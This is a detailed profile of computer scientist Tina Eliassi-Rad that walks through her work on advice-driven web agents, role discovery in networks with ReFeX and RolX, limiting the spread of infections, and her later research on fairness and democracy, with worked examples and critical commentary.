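# Tina Eliassi-Rad: career and research from Wisconsin to Northeastern

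## Who is Tina Eliassi-Rad, and how did she come to machine learning?

Tina Eliassi-Rad is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning and networks. She is the Joseph E. Aoun Professor at Northeastern University in Boston and a core faculty member of its Network Science Institute and its Institute for Experiential AI. Earlier she worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory in California, and taught at Rutgers University in New Jersey. Her Northeastern faculty page lists her research interests as data mining, machine learning, network science, and ethics and artificial intelligence. She began working on ethics and artificial intelligence around 2016.

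Machine learning means building programs whose behaviour comes from data rather than from handwritten instructions. Data mining, a closely related field, uses computation to find patterns in large collections of data. A network, or graph, is a set of things, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them, called edges. People and their friendships form a network, as do Web pages and the hyperlinks between them. An artificial neural network is something different, a layered mathematical function with many numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using examples.

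### Degrees and posts

Her curriculum vitae, Eliassi-Rad (2021), supplies every date here but the last, which comes from a news report by Northeastern University.

- 1993: BS in computer sciences, University of Wisconsin–Madison
- 1995: MS in computer science, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign
- 2001: PhD in computer sciences, with a minor in mathematical statistics, University of Wisconsin–Madison
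- September 2001 to September 2010: member of technical staff and principal investigator, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory
- September 2009 to May 2016: Rutgers University, as a visitor for the first year, then assistant professor, then associate professor with tenure from July 2012
- January 2016 onwards: Northeastern University, as associate professor with tenure, then full professor from July 2020
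- September 2023: first Joseph E. Aoun Professor at Northeastern

Eliassi-Rad's jobs overlapped both times she changed employers. Livermore still employed her during her visiting year at Rutgers, and she held positions at both Rutgers and Northeastern for the first five months of 2016.

### A change of mind in graduate school

In the Santa Fe Institute's 2021 podcast interview *Tina Eliassi-Rad on Democracies as Complex Systems*, Eliassi-Rad traced her interest in computers to the magazines that her father, an electrical engineer, had at home. She was good at mathematics and chose computer science. She entered graduate school knowing that she "didn't want to do AI", but then took a machine learning class and loved the material.

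This was in the mid-1990s, when, as she remembers it, nobody cared about the subject and about twelve people were involved. The students were "guinea pigs" for a textbook that Tom Mitchell, a leading figure in the young field, was still writing. She did not say where she took the class. It could have been at Illinois or Wisconsin, because she moved from the first to the second in the middle of the decade and Mitchell's book came out in 1997. She was recalling this a quarter of a century later, but by 1998 she was running machine learning experiments at Wisconsin.

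Her doctoral adviser there was Jude Shavlik, who had spent years on ways to put human knowledge into neural networks. In 1994, Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell published a method for turning logical rules into the starting weights of a neural network. The method is an example of theory refinement, in which a person supplies approximate rules (the "theory") and the learning program corrects them with examples. Eliassi-Rad applied theory refinement to the Web.

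### How Wawa turned advice into a neural network

At the time, people could program a personal search assistant by hand, but it never improved, or train one from scratch, which required labeling a great many pages as good or bad. Eliassi-Rad (2001), in *Building Intelligent Agents That Learn to Retrieve and Extract Information*, took a middle approach with the Wisconsin Adaptive Web Assistant, or Wawa. A user gave it advice in a small formal language, with rules of the form "when *condition* then *action*", and Wawa converted the rules into two neural networks. ScorePage rated pages from −10 to 10, and ScoreLink rated hyperlinks from −25 to 25, which determined where Wawa looked next.

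Take a rule that she used as an illustration, for finding a particular person's pages:

*when consecutive(Professor ?FirstName ?LastName) then show page*

The question marks are variables. In a search for Joe Smith, Wawa fills them with "Joe" and "Smith". The rule then becomes part of ScorePage in these steps.

1. Wawa reads a page through a sliding window, typically 15 words wide, that moves along one word at a time. The rule needs three inputs: whether the word left of centre is "Professor", whether the centre word is "Joe", and whether the word to the right is "Smith". Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false.
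2. Wawa adds a new unit to the middle layer of the neural network and connects the three inputs to it, each with a weight of 5.
3. It gives that unit a threshold high enough that two matches out of three will not do. Eliassi-Rad and Shavlik (2002), in *A System for Building Intelligent Agents that Learn to Retrieve and Extract*, state the formula: the initial weight times the number of conditions less one half. Here that is 5 × (3 − 0.5) = 12.5.
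4. It connects the unit to the output with a weight that reflects the strength of the advice. Plain "show page" counts as moderate advice, and the weight is 2.5.

When the window reaches the words "Professor Joe Smith", the inputs add up to 15, which exceeds the threshold by 2.5. The unit applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gets about 0.92. Multiplying this by 2.5 adds roughly 2.3 points to the page's score. On "Professor Jane Smith", only two inputs match, so the sum falls 2.5 short, the unit's value is about 0.08, and the page gains 0.2 points. On Wawa's scale, scores above 0 and up to 5 were "okay", those above 5 and up to 9 were "good", and those above 9 were "perfect", so one moderate rule could not raise a page's score much by itself. The home-page finder Eliassi-Rad built on the system had 76 general rules.

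Wawa finds the highest value that each such unit reaches anywhere on the page before calculating the final score. A rule can therefore require two phrases, such as the names of two baseball teams, even when they are too far apart to fit in the window together.

Advice also made the learning problem manageable. There were about a million possible inputs, because each of tens of thousands of words could appear in the title, the address or any slot of the window. The rules put large weights on the few inputs that the user had mentioned and left the rest close to zero. Training could still strengthen those near-zero connections later if a word that nobody had thought of proved useful.

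Training used backpropagation, the standard method, which measures the output error and works backwards through the layers to correct the weights. If the user rated the Joe Smith page "terrible", the correction would lower the weight of 2.5, and the rule would count for less next time. Eliassi-Rad used the word "advice" because the system could depart from such rules.

ScoreLink needed no ratings from anyone. Wawa predicted the value of a link before following it, fetched the page, and treated the gap between the prediction and a revised estimate as an error to correct. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that its own actions bring. Say that a link leads from page A to page B, that B's best link leads to C and its second best to D, and that C's best link leads to E. Provided the link from B to C looks worth following, the revised value of the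 link from A to B is

cost(B) + page(B) + γ[cost(C) + page(C)] + γ² max(0, link(B→D), link(C→E))

Here *page* is the ScorePage rating, *link* is the ScoreLink prediction, *cost* is a negative number for download time, and γ, set at 0.95, makes later rewards count slightly less. The textbook version of the method leaves out the link from B to D, as if a searcher who had gone on to C could never turn back. Eliassi-Rad included it because a sensible search of the Web always follows the best link seen so far.

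### Finding home pages

For the first test, in 1998, she built an agent to find people's home pages. She drew 215 names at random from an online list of researchers in machine learning and a neighbouring field, and held back 100 for the test. She wrote the agent's rules in a day, without including anything specific to those fields, and spent parts of two or three more days adjusting them by hand using another 100 of the names. That left 15 names for training the agent, ten to learn from and five to determine when to stop.

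Wawa found 92 of the 100 home pages. Ahoy!, which another research group built specifically to find home pages, found 79, even though it used nine search engines and Wawa used five. The people search on HotBot, a commercial search engine, found 66. Wawa listed the right page at an average position of 1.3, compared with 12 for HotBot.

Most of this lead came from the advice. With the same 76 rules and no training, Wawa found 90 home pages. When Eliassi-Rad removed 28 of the rules, the untrained version found 83 and the trained one 89. The gain from training was not statistically significant with either set of rules. With the full set, however, training reduced the average number of pages Wawa fetched before reaching the right one from 31 to 22. This reduction is better evidence than the success rates for her claim that feedback from the Web improved the choice of links.

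By 2001 Wawa had a much stronger rival in Google, which she had not been able to include in 1998. Google found 95 of the 100 home pages in a refreshed test set, while Wawa found 91 when it started from five other search engines and 96 when it started from Google's results. By then Wawa was useful mainly for reordering Google's results, which it did well, placing home pages at an average position of 1.12 against Google's 2.01. It did worst with common names. When searching for a researcher called Charles "Chuck" Anderson, it filled its queue with the pages of other Chuck Andersons, including a car dealership. She attributed Google's strength to PageRank, a formula that ranks pages by their place in the network of links, regardless of their content.

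In a separate trial that year, her modified formula for links found 91 home pages, fetching an average of 22 pages to reach each one, while the textbook formula found 89 and fetched an average of 28.

### Pulling facts out of text

The second half of the dissertation deals with information extraction, the task of picking particular facts out of a document, such as the speaker's name in a seminar notice. Eliassi-Rad saw it as nearly the reverse of a search that finds a home page from a person's name, because an extractor starts with the page and returns the name. Wawa therefore listed every phrase in a document that might be a speaker's name, put each in turn into the variables of the advice, and used ScorePage to rate the document as if that phrase had been the query. It returned the phrases that scored above a threshold learned from a separate set of examples.

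She tested this on 485 seminar announcements from Carnegie Mellon University, a standard collection, so she could compare Wawa with published results for seven other systems. She wrote nine rules about speakers and ten about locations in half a day and did not adjust them afterwards. Precision is the share of extracted answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the system finds, and F1 combines the two into one score. The table gives percentages for Wawa and the two strongest other systems. One was a hidden Markov model, which treats text as the output of a chain of unseen states. The other, BWI, combined many small patterns that mark where an answer starts and ends.

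| System | Speaker: precision | Speaker: recall | Speaker: F1 | Location: precision | Location: recall | Location: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wawa, advice only | 29.5 | 96.8 | 45.2 | 29.2 | 98.2 | 45.0 |
| Wawa, after training | 61.5 | 86.6 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 78.8 |
| Hidden Markov model | 77.9 | 75.2 | 76.6 | 83.0 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| BWI | 79.1 | 59.2 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 69.6 | 76.7 |

The balance between advice and training is the reverse of that in the home-page results. Advice alone found nearly every correct answer but also many wrong ones. Training removed many of the wrong ones, but almost four in ten of the speaker names that the trained system returned were still wrong. The trained system led the hidden Markov model on locations by a fifth of a point, and Eliassi-Rad noted that she lacked the data to test any of these differences for significance.

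Two harder tasks used sentences from biomedical abstracts. In one, Wawa had to pair yeast proteins with their locations in the cell; in the other, it had to pair genes with the disorders linked to them. Michael Waddell, a medical student who was also working towards a PhD, wrote the advice. Eliassi-Rad compared Wawa with a system built by Soumya Ray and Mark Craven, a member of her dissertation committee. Wawa did better on the protein task, but on the gene task it did better only at recall above 40%. A version that needed less computation, because it trained on only a sample of the wrong answers, never matched the precision of Ray and Craven's system on the gene task. In her chapter on related work, she wrote that Wawa had outperformed Ray and Craven's system in both domains, which overstates the gene result.

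She also claimed that advice reduces the need for labelled examples, but this was not tested enough. On the seminar notices, Wawa trained on the same data splits as most of its rivals, so the comparison cannot show that it needed fewer examples. In the biomedical tasks, its scores were still rising when the examples ran out, steeply for the genes. It also learned quite well there from just two rules, which only named the things to extract. She reasonably took this as a sign that the rules did not have the answers built in, but it also suggests that much of Wawa's performance depended on the examples.

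In her dissertation, Eliassi-Rad reported finding no earlier use of theory refinement for information extraction. A year later, she and Shavlik cited one, a system from 2000 by Ronen Feldman and colleagues. That system suggested changes to the rules and left a person to decide on them, while Wawa made its changes automatically.

She named speed and comprehensibility as Wawa's main limitations. The search agent had to download and analyse many pages, and the extractor had to score a huge number of combinations. The gene task alone produced about 245,000 wrong pairings to train against. Users could read the advice they supplied, but after training the knowledge was stored in the neural network's weights, and the best she could offer was a program that drew the network on the screen. Users also had to write their advice in Wawa's own notation. Agents built on large language models can now search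 for and extract information when asked in ordinary words, often with no labelled examples for the task.

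## What did she work on at Livermore and Rutgers?

After her doctorate, Eliassi-Rad went to Livermore rather than a university because, as she said in the Santa Fe Institute interview, she "thought academics were weird". Physicists there were simulating explosions on very large computers, and by her account they "weren't really looking at the output". Her first work was building statistical indexes to make that output searchable.

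### Indexes for simulated explosions

A physics simulation typically divides space into small cells and repeatedly calculates temperature, pressure and other variables in each cell as simulated time passes. The output can fill terabytes. Without an index, a physicist who wants to know where the material became both hot and dense would have to read through all of it. An index is a much smaller summary that a program can search instead. The simplest kind stores the average of each variable over each block of cells, with large blocks for a quick look and small ones for detail.

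Her co-authors on this work, Terence Critchlow, Ghaleb Abdulla and Chuck Baldwin, were already building a system called AQSim with the University of Vermont. Abdulla, Baldwin and colleagues wrote in *Approximate Ad-hoc Query Engine for Simulation Data* that it aimed to reduce both the storage simulation data needs and the time it takes to access the data. AQSim answered queries using statistical models of the data, so its answers were approximate and the raw output could be archived.

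Eliassi-Rad's own papers on the problem begin with one at KDD, a leading data mining conference, in July 2002. By 2005 she and Critchlow had a three-part design, which they described in *A hybrid approach for multiresolution modeling of large-scale scientific data* (2005). The index stores:

- a model of the simulated space at several resolutions, which records where each region is and what it connects to
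- clusters of data points with similar physical values, regardless of where they are
- links from each cluster to the regions that contain its points

They left position and time out of the clustering because similar conditions can occur far apart. A search for hot, dense material can go to the right cluster first and then follow the links to the places where that material occurs. The linking step used ideas from information retrieval, Wawa's field.

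Another Livermore paper, *Multivariate Clustering of Large-Scale Simulation Data* (2003), describes a way to do the clustering. It treats the values at each point as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions, a measure called cosine similarity. Points with the values (2, 4) and (3, 6) count as identical because their proportions are the same. Comparing every pair of n points takes on the order of n² steps, but the geometry of angles lets the program compare each point with only the few that meet the user's threshold. The measure's weakness is that adding a constant to one variable, as in converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, changes the direction. Eliassi-Rad and Critchlow wrote a 2004 technical report on this kind of measure, subtitled "Beware of Offsets".

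### From physics to networks

Eliassi-Rad said in the interview that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, much of the funding moved to the idea of "if we could have only connected the dots". She also credited Google and PageRank with reviving interest in networks. She said she then "shifted completely" to machine learning, data mining and complex networks.

Her publications changed more slowly. According to her curriculum vitae, Eliassi-Rad (2021), she joined Livermore in the same month as the attacks, so nearly all her work on simulations came after them. Her papers on simulation data appeared in 2002, 2003 and 2005. Her first network paper, written with two co-authors for a symposium on AI for homeland security, dates from March 2005, the same month as the hybrid index. It dealt with "semantic graphs", networks whose nodes and edges have types. In 2006 she began co-leading a $12.5 million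 Livermore project on "predictive knowledge systems", and after that nearly all her papers were about networks.

The subject of the symposium fits the reason she gave for the switch. But the switch took over three years to show up in her publications, a delay she doesn't mention in her short account. Papers lag behind funding, and the earliest grant on her CV dates from 2004, so we can't tell from her CV when the funding shifted.

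### Roles and communities

From October 2008, Livermore funded Eliassi-Rad to work on role discovery, which offered a way around the limits of many methods for classifying the nodes of a network. These methods assume that linked nodes are alike, a tendency called homophily, and need a good share of the nodes to be labelled already. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar computer network may have no labels at all.

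Role discovery groups nodes that hold the same kind of position in a network, even if they are far apart. Community detection, the more familiar task, groups nodes that have many links to one another. In a company, the sales department might be a community, while "manager" would be a role with members in every department. Sociologists had long studied roles in networks of a few dozen people. Under one of their definitions, two nodes are regularly equivalent if they are equally related to equivalent others. Large real networks rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Eliassi-Rad and her colleagues looked for nodes with similar measurements.

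*It's Who You Know* (Henderson, Gallagher et al., 2011) introduced ReFeX (Recursive Feature eXtraction), which produces these measurements. Eliassi-Rad was a co-author, and Keith Henderson and Brian Gallagher were junior members of her project at Livermore.

1. It counts each node's edges, a number called the node's degree. If edges have directions or weights, it makes separate counts for those.
2. It looks at the node, its neighbours and all the edges among them, which together form the node's "egonet". It counts the edges inside the egonet and the edges that lead out of it.
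3. For every measurement so far, it adds two more: the sum and the mean of that measurement over the node's neighbours.
4. It removes near-duplicates and repeats step 3 on the results, so that the second round takes in the neighbours of neighbours. It stops when a round adds nothing new.

Without the pruning in step 4, the number of measurements would grow exponentially. To prune them, ReFeX first converts each measurement to a coarse rank. The lowest half of the nodes get 0, the lowest half of the remainder get 1, and so on. If the ranks from two measurements are within a set tolerance of each other at every node, ReFeX keeps only the simpler measurement. The tolerance goes up by one each round, which guarantees that the process ends. On a network of 81,000 computers, 22 basic measurements became 373 in four rounds.

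A small network illustrates the measurements. It has two hubs joined by an edge, and each hub has three leaves. Each hub has degree 4, and the mean degree of its neighbours is (1 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.75. Each leaf has degree 1, and its only neighbour has degree 4.

| Nodes | Degree | Mean degree of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hubs | 4 | 1.75 |
| 6 leaves | 1 | 4 |

A community method would split this network at the middle edge and group each hub with its own leaves. But the hubs have identical rows in the table, so a method that works from the table has to treat them alike.

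### How RolX finds the roles

Henderson, Gallagher and colleagues (2012), in *RolX*, turned such tables into roles, again with Eliassi-Rad as a co-author. Call the table V, with n rows for the nodes and f columns for the measurements. RolX (Role eXtraction) looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product is close to V:

V ≈ GF

G has a row for each node and a column for each of r roles, and its entries show how much the node belongs to each role. F has a row for each role, giving that role's measurements. In the example, two roles reproduce V exactly. The rows of F are (4, 1.75) and (1, 4). Both hubs have the row (1, 0) in G, so they get the same role, and each leaf has the row (0, 1).

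Nodes in real networks are usually mixtures of roles. A node with the row (0.5, 0.5), half in each role, would have about 2.5 edges and neighbours with a mean degree of about 2.9. Negative entries are banned, which makes the mixtures easier to interpret because a node cannot hold a negative share of a role.

More roles generally allow a closer fit, so RolX needs a rule for choosing their number. It uses minimum description length, which favours the number of roles that gives the shortest complete description of V. The length in bits is

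L = M + E, with M = b·r·(n + f)

M is the cost of writing down G and F at b bits per number, and E is the cost of correcting the errors that remain in GF. Each new role increases M and should reduce E. For E, RolX adds up V log(V/GF) − V + GF over all the entries, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Henderson and colleagues chose this over the usual squared error because the errors did not follow a bell curve. (Eight nodes and two measurements are too little data for a second role to pay for itself, so the example simply assumes two.)

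RolX needs no settings from the user, although the ReFeX measurements it uses depend on default values for the ranking and the tolerance. RolX's running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. ReFeX took about five hours on an ordinary processor to process its largest test network, which had 840,000 nodes and 1.4 million edges.

### Tests on internet traffic

Both papers used the same five records of internet traffic. Four came from one organisation's network and covered the hour after noon on four consecutive days. The fifth came from another organisation's network about a year later. Each record had between 57,000 and 207,000 nodes, each of which was an IP address. The task was to predict whether a computer's main traffic was Web pages, lookups of internet names, or peer-to-peer file sharing. Peer-to-peer machines made up 12% of the labelled computers on the second day and 62%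 on the fourth.

In the main experiments, the program learned from labelled computers in one record and then classified the computers in another record that had no labels.

| Learned from | Tested on | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, first organisation | Another day, same organisation | ReFeX measurements | 82–91% |
| One day, first organisation | Second organisation | ReFeX measurements | 55–85% |
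| All four days, first organisation | Second organisation | ReFeX measurements | 77% |
| First organisation, average of tests | Second organisation | 373 ReFeX measurements | 71% |
| First organisation, average of tests | Second organisation | 9 RolX roles | 85% |

The last two rows come from the RolX paper and are the best evidence for roles. Nine roles did better than the 373 measurements they summarised, even though Henderson and colleagues used a stronger classifier on the raw measurements. The summary probably dropped details specific to the first organisation. Henderson and colleagues could not distinguish the two methods in tests between days at the same organisation. All the tests across organisations used the same hour of traffic at the same second organisation as the target, so the 14-point gain was measured on only one target network.

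Description length also did its job here. It selected nine roles, and accuracy was highest with between seven and eleven.

A smaller test used data from phones that 94 people at MIT carried for a year, linking phones that came within about five metres of each other. Trained on one month and tested on the next, RolX identified the business school students with 83% accuracy on average and the Media Lab's graduate students with 76%. It did worse after training on September or May, when term was starting or ending and people may have behaved differently.

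### Matching people across networks

If a node's measurements stay similar across networks, they can also reveal who it is. Henderson and colleagues tested this by taking a node in one network, ranking all the nodes in a second network by how close their ReFeX measurements were to that node's, and counting the guesses needed to reach the right one. In the traffic data, ReFeX found over 45% of the test addresses within the first 1% of guesses, even at the second organisation a year later.

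The hardest test was matching users between a network of who followed whom on Twitter and a network of who mentioned whom. ReFeX found Barack Obama's account on its fifth guess, while simpler measurements needed 24 guesses. But for the least active users, every method did worse than random guessing. On text messages between mobile phones, ReFeX did slightly worse than simpler measurements when every method had to identify the 1,000 busiest users. It did better only when each method chose which users it was tested on, which the researchers acknowledged was not a fair comparison.

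The 2011 paper mentioned the danger to people whose information appears in supposedly anonymous data. Eliassi-Rad later gave a talk on this danger, *Structural Features Threaten Privacy Across Social Graphs* (2014).

### What the roles mean

RolX returns numbered roles, and people have to work out what they represent. Henderson and colleagues ran it on a network of 1,589 network scientists, with edges between co-authors. A standard community method found 22 communities in the largest connected part. RolX found four roles:

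- "bridge" authors, such as Albert-László Barabási and Mark Newman, who connect groups
- "tight-knit" authors, whose co-authors also write with one another
- "pathy" authors, who belong to long, thin chains
- "main-stream" authors, who make up most of the network

These names are fairly loose. Elsewhere in the paper, the "main-stream" authors are called "peripheral" and described as having few co-authors and positions far from the centre. The choice between three and four roles was also close, since the description took 22,149 bits with three and 22,198 with four.

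The most convincing example is a network of 105 political books, with edges between books that the same customers often bought. The liberal and conservative books form separate communities. RolX instead separated the central books from the peripheral ones within each community, so it could match a liberal bestseller with its conservative counterpart. Roles and communities describe different aspects of a network, and an analyst can use both.

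### Incomplete networks and the spread of infections

At Rutgers, Eliassi-Rad also studied networks that are only partly observed. She said in the interview that however big a network is, "it's not complete because you're not omniscient". The practical problem is choosing which nodes to ask about when each query takes time or money.

This is hard because, in the two-hub network, an observer who knows only the first hub and its four neighbours can't tell the second hub from a leaf. Each has one visible edge, but querying the second hub reveals three new nodes, while querying a leaf reveals none. An algorithm has to estimate the hidden parts of the network or learn from its earlier queries. Eliassi-Rad, her then postdoc Sucheta Soundarajan and others published two algorithms for choosing the queries, MaxOutProbe in 2015 and MaxReach in 2016. By 2019 Eliassi-Rad was using deep reinforcement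 learning on the problem.

Another series of papers, from 2010 onwards, dealt with slowing the spread of things such as diseases, computer viruses and rumours through a network by removing nodes or edges. Removing a node corresponds to vaccinating a person or switching off a machine, and removing an edge corresponds to closing a route. In a tutorial, Koutra, Eliassi-Rad and Faloutsos (2014) stated the edge version of the task as cutting *k* edges to minimise dissemination.

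The largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix is a useful guide to whether an infection will fade quickly. The matrix is a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and its largest eigenvalue measures how fast the number of possible routes grows as the routes get longer. In standard models, an infection fades quickly if this eigenvalue times the infection rate, divided by the recovery rate, is below 1.

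For the two-hub network the eigenvalue is 2.30. Cutting the edge between the hubs or removing a whole hub lowers it to 1.73, while cutting the edge to a leaf lowers it only to 2.18. If nodes recover at twice the rate at which they infect a neighbour, the eigenvalue has to fall below 2 for an outbreak to die out, so cutting the edge to a leaf is not enough.

A network with millions of edges has too many combinations of cuts to try them all, so fast algorithms estimate how much each edge contributes to the largest eigenvalue and cut the edges that contribute most. This can go wrong when the second-largest eigenvalue is nearly as big, because it becomes the largest after the cuts. In 2015 Eliassi-Rad, her student L. T. Le and Hanghang Tong published MET, an algorithm for networks whose top eigenvalues are close together.

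### Who paid for the research and who used it

National security money paid for much of this research. The ReFeX paper acknowledges support from the US Department of Energy, through Livermore, and the Army Research Laboratory. The RolX paper adds IARPA, which funds advanced research for the intelligence agencies, and DARPA, which does the same for the military. Livermore continued to support Eliassi-Rad after she left. The table shows some of the larger grants on her CV. Most of them covered whole teams, so the amounts are larger than what she had to spend.

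| Funder | Subject | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, internal | Predictive knowledge systems | 2006–2008 | $12.5 million |
| Livermore, internal | Role discovery | 2008–2011 | $1.3 million |
| Livermore, to Rutgers | Five grants on roles, network change and computer security | 2010–2015 | $528,000 |
| Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Two grants on the robustness of networks | 2010–2017 | $1.76 million, of which Rutgers received $382,000 |
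| DARPA | Spread of information in social media | 2012–2015 | $387,000 for Rutgers |
| National Science Foundation | Spread of malware on the Web | 2013–2018 | $1 million, of which Rutgers received $333,000 |

According to Eliassi-Rad's professional biography, her algorithms are part of IBM System G, a set of tools for analysing networks, and the Stanford Network Analysis Project (SNAP), a collection of free software led by Jure Leskovec. Tong, a co-author of the ReFeX and RolX papers, was working at IBM when they appeared. Leskovec also taught RolX in *CS224W*, his Stanford course on networks (Leskovec, 2018).

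By then, researchers were increasingly using graph neural networks. Like ReFeX, these combine each node's information with that of its neighbours, but they learn from data how to combine it, while ReFeX always takes sums and means.

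## Why did her research turn to the social effects of algorithms, and what has it produced?

Eliassi-Rad has given two explanations for the change. The more dramatic one appears in a 2023 Northeastern University news report, *World-renowned computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad installed as inaugural Joseph E. Aoun Professor*. She said that she used to choose problems out of curiosity, "without worrying too much" about their effects on society. In 2016, the year she moved to Northeastern, she learned that some of her work "had proved useful for global and national security", and she had "a crisis of conscience". After that, she said, the effect on society became a central concern of her research. She did not identify the work or its users.

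Two years earlier, in the Santa Fe Institute interview, she gave a more ordinary explanation. About five years before the interview, her friend Danielle Allen at Harvard had asked her to give a public talk on AI and ethics, and she said "that's where I basically got started on fairness and machine learning". Her work on democracy began with an invitation to a workshop in Bristol in January 2018. She did not mention a crisis. The two accounts are compatible but incomplete, since the later one gives her motive and this one describes how the work began.

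### How well the accounts fit her record

Eliassi-Rad's CV supports the Harvard story, with a small correction to the date. It lists a public lecture at Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics in November 2017, four years before the interview. That lecture is the earliest of her listed invited talks at an ethics centre. She gave talks on bioethics, privacy and fair lending in 2018, and published her first paper on democracy in 2019.

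The story of the crisis is harder to check. She can't have first discovered in 2016 that her research had security purposes. Livermore's Global Security Directorate gave her an award in 2010 for work on detecting cyber attacks, and the title of one of her later grants from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency includes the words "Counter-WMD Operations". She may have learned in 2016 that someone had used a particular result, which would fit her words, but nothing on the CV confirms it.

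She had also thought about the effects of such work before 2016. In 2014 she and her students published two workshop papers on de-anonymisation, the privacy danger that the ReFeX paper had mentioned. One appeared at a workshop on data ethics, and the other was *Threatening Privacy across Social Graphs*. The same year, she and the philosopher Branden Fitelson published *A Proposal for Decreasing Geographical Inequality in College Admissions* in a book on affirmative action. These papers were sidelines to her main research, but they suggest that she later judged herself a little too harshly.

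She also continued her security research. The table lists the main defence grants on her 2021 CV that began in 2018, along with the grants for work on algorithms in society.

| Funder | Subject | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army Research Laboratory | Protecting computer networks from manipulation | 2018–2023 | $1.73 million |
| DARPA | Coordinated defence against cyber attacks | 2018–2021 | $1.25 million for Northeastern |
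| US Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Choosing actions when a network is only partly known | 2018–2021 | $250,000 |
| Volkswagen Foundation | Two grants on manipulation and autonomy online | 2019–2024 | €1.59 million, of which Northeastern received €419,000 |
| Northeastern, internal | Algorithms in criminal justice | 2019–2021 | $35,000 |

Her publications on Northeastern University's website include a 2025 paper on CELEST, a system for detecting cyber threats across organisations. She never said she would give up security research, and defending networks is easier to reconcile with a crisis of conscience than some other military work would be. After 2016, she added a second line of research with a much smaller budget.

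### Her central claim

Eliassi-Rad writes on her website that "ML systems are not islands." Computer scientists usually choose an objective function, a formula that scores a program's performance, and then look for the program with the best score. She objects that the program then operates in a society with feedback, memory, randomness and hierarchy, most of which the formula leaves out.

In the interview, she gave the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a person's blood. It works less well on dark skin, which she said people had known since the 1980s. A program that learns from years of oximeter readings could match them perfectly and still be wrong about dark-skinned patients. Improving its score would not reveal the problem, because the score is based on the same flawed readings.

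She also suggested using machine learning to examine the system itself. A program could try to infer a policy's purpose from the data on how it was carried out alone, and a mismatch with the government's stated purpose would be a reason to object. Her example was New York's stop-and-frisk policing, where she thought the data looked like the result of a policy of harassing young people of colour.

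### Democracy as a complex system

The Bristol workshop led to two papers. The physicist Karoline Wiesner was first author of *Stability of Democracies* (2019), and Eliassi-Rad was first author of *What Science Can Do for Democracy* (2020). Both papers examine whether democratic backsliding, the gradual loss of civil liberties and political participation, is a form of instability in a complex system.

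The researchers came from physics, philosophy, economics and other fields and used "stability" to mean different things, so they distinguished it from robustness. A stable system persists and resists being pushed off course, unlike a ball on top of a peak. A robust system behaves the same way when its small parts change.

In the 2020 paper, Eliassi-Rad and her co-authors argue that markets, media and politics change the democratic institutions they operate within. A common model in political science and economics instead treats those institutions as a self-enforcing equilibrium, a steady framework that markets, media and politics do not change. In the interview she described one feedback loop. Economic inequality gives some people more political influence and leaves citizens with less shared experience. Those who lose out conclude that the system isn't for them, shared norms weaken, and demagogues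 find an audience. But inequality can also be stabilising if it drives unhappy citizens to organise, which requires political knowledge and access to public debate.

The paper recommends that institutions use regulation to increase diversity, monitor feedback, and keep society connected and transparent. It advises people who want to defend democracy to find credible messengers in groups that have become estranged, accept that they can't fully control their message, and persist.

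This work is better at describing how a democracy might fail than at predicting when. When interviewer Michael Garfield asked how much randomness a democracy can take, she said it depended on the context. The Bristol group had also tried to pick a single parameter for modeling democracy. Some chose freedom of speech, others the separation of powers or equal treatment under the law, and the answers varied with where people had grown up. A testable model would need some agreement on what to measure.

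### RAWLSNET: fairness as a set of equations

*RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021), which Eliassi-Rad co-authored, addresses a much narrower question and answers it with a calculation. It starts from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chance of a desirable job, whatever their background.

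The program works on a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes or influences to the things they affect, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. The user sorts the variables into those that justify unequal outcomes, such as talent, those that do not, such as gender or family wealth, and the rest. The user also names a target, such as a good job, and a decision that someone can change, such as college admissions. RAWLSNET then looks for probabilities for that decision which satisfy

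P(job | talent) = P(job | talent, background)

for every level of talent and every background. These equations are linear, so they are easy to solve.

For example, suppose a college has equally talented wealthy and poorer applicants, and admits half of the wealthy ones. Wealthy applicants have an 80% chance of a good job if they attend the college and 50% if they don't, so their overall chance is 65%. For poorer applicants, the two figures are 70% and 30%. If the college admits a share *x* of them, their overall chance is 70*x* + 30(1 − *x*), which equals 65 when *x* is 0.875, so the college would have to admit 87.5% of them to equalize the two groups' chances. If it admitted 80% of the wealthy applicants, *x* would have to be 1.1, which is impossible. In such cases, RAWLSNET finds the solution with the smallest squared error.

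Real colleges know applicants' test scores but not their talent, so RAWLSNET solves for an admission rate at each test score. It changes admissions instead of hiring because Liu and colleagues also wanted employers to keep choosing the best-qualified candidates. Admitting a larger number of talented poor students lets them gain qualifications before they apply for jobs.

The table shows one comparison from each of three tests. The election test uses probabilities the researchers made up, the staff test uses synthetic data from IBM, and the student test uses data about real students in India.

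| Outcome | Groups compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaders winning an election | No political family / political family | 42.3% / 74.1% | 62.6% / 68.2% |
| Staff with doctorates getting a promotion | Women / men | 36.5% / 40.2% | 34.8% / 34.8% |
| Students with high school scores getting a good salary | Women / men | 33.9% / 61.9% | 47.8% / 47.8% |

RAWLSNET satisfied its equations, but the equations leave out things that people would care about. In the IBM data, both women and men ended up with a lower chance of promotion at four of the five education levels. The principle, as RAWLSNET encodes it, requires only equal chances, so it can be satisfied even if everyone does worse. In the election example, the chance of winning rose by about 20 percentage points for candidates from outside political families and fell by about six for those from political families. Unless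 nearly four in five candidates come from political families, these changes would mean more winners than before, with no added seats. Users can add limits on the totals. When Liu and colleagues capped college admissions at 50% in another example, full equality was no longer possible, but the result was closer to it than before.

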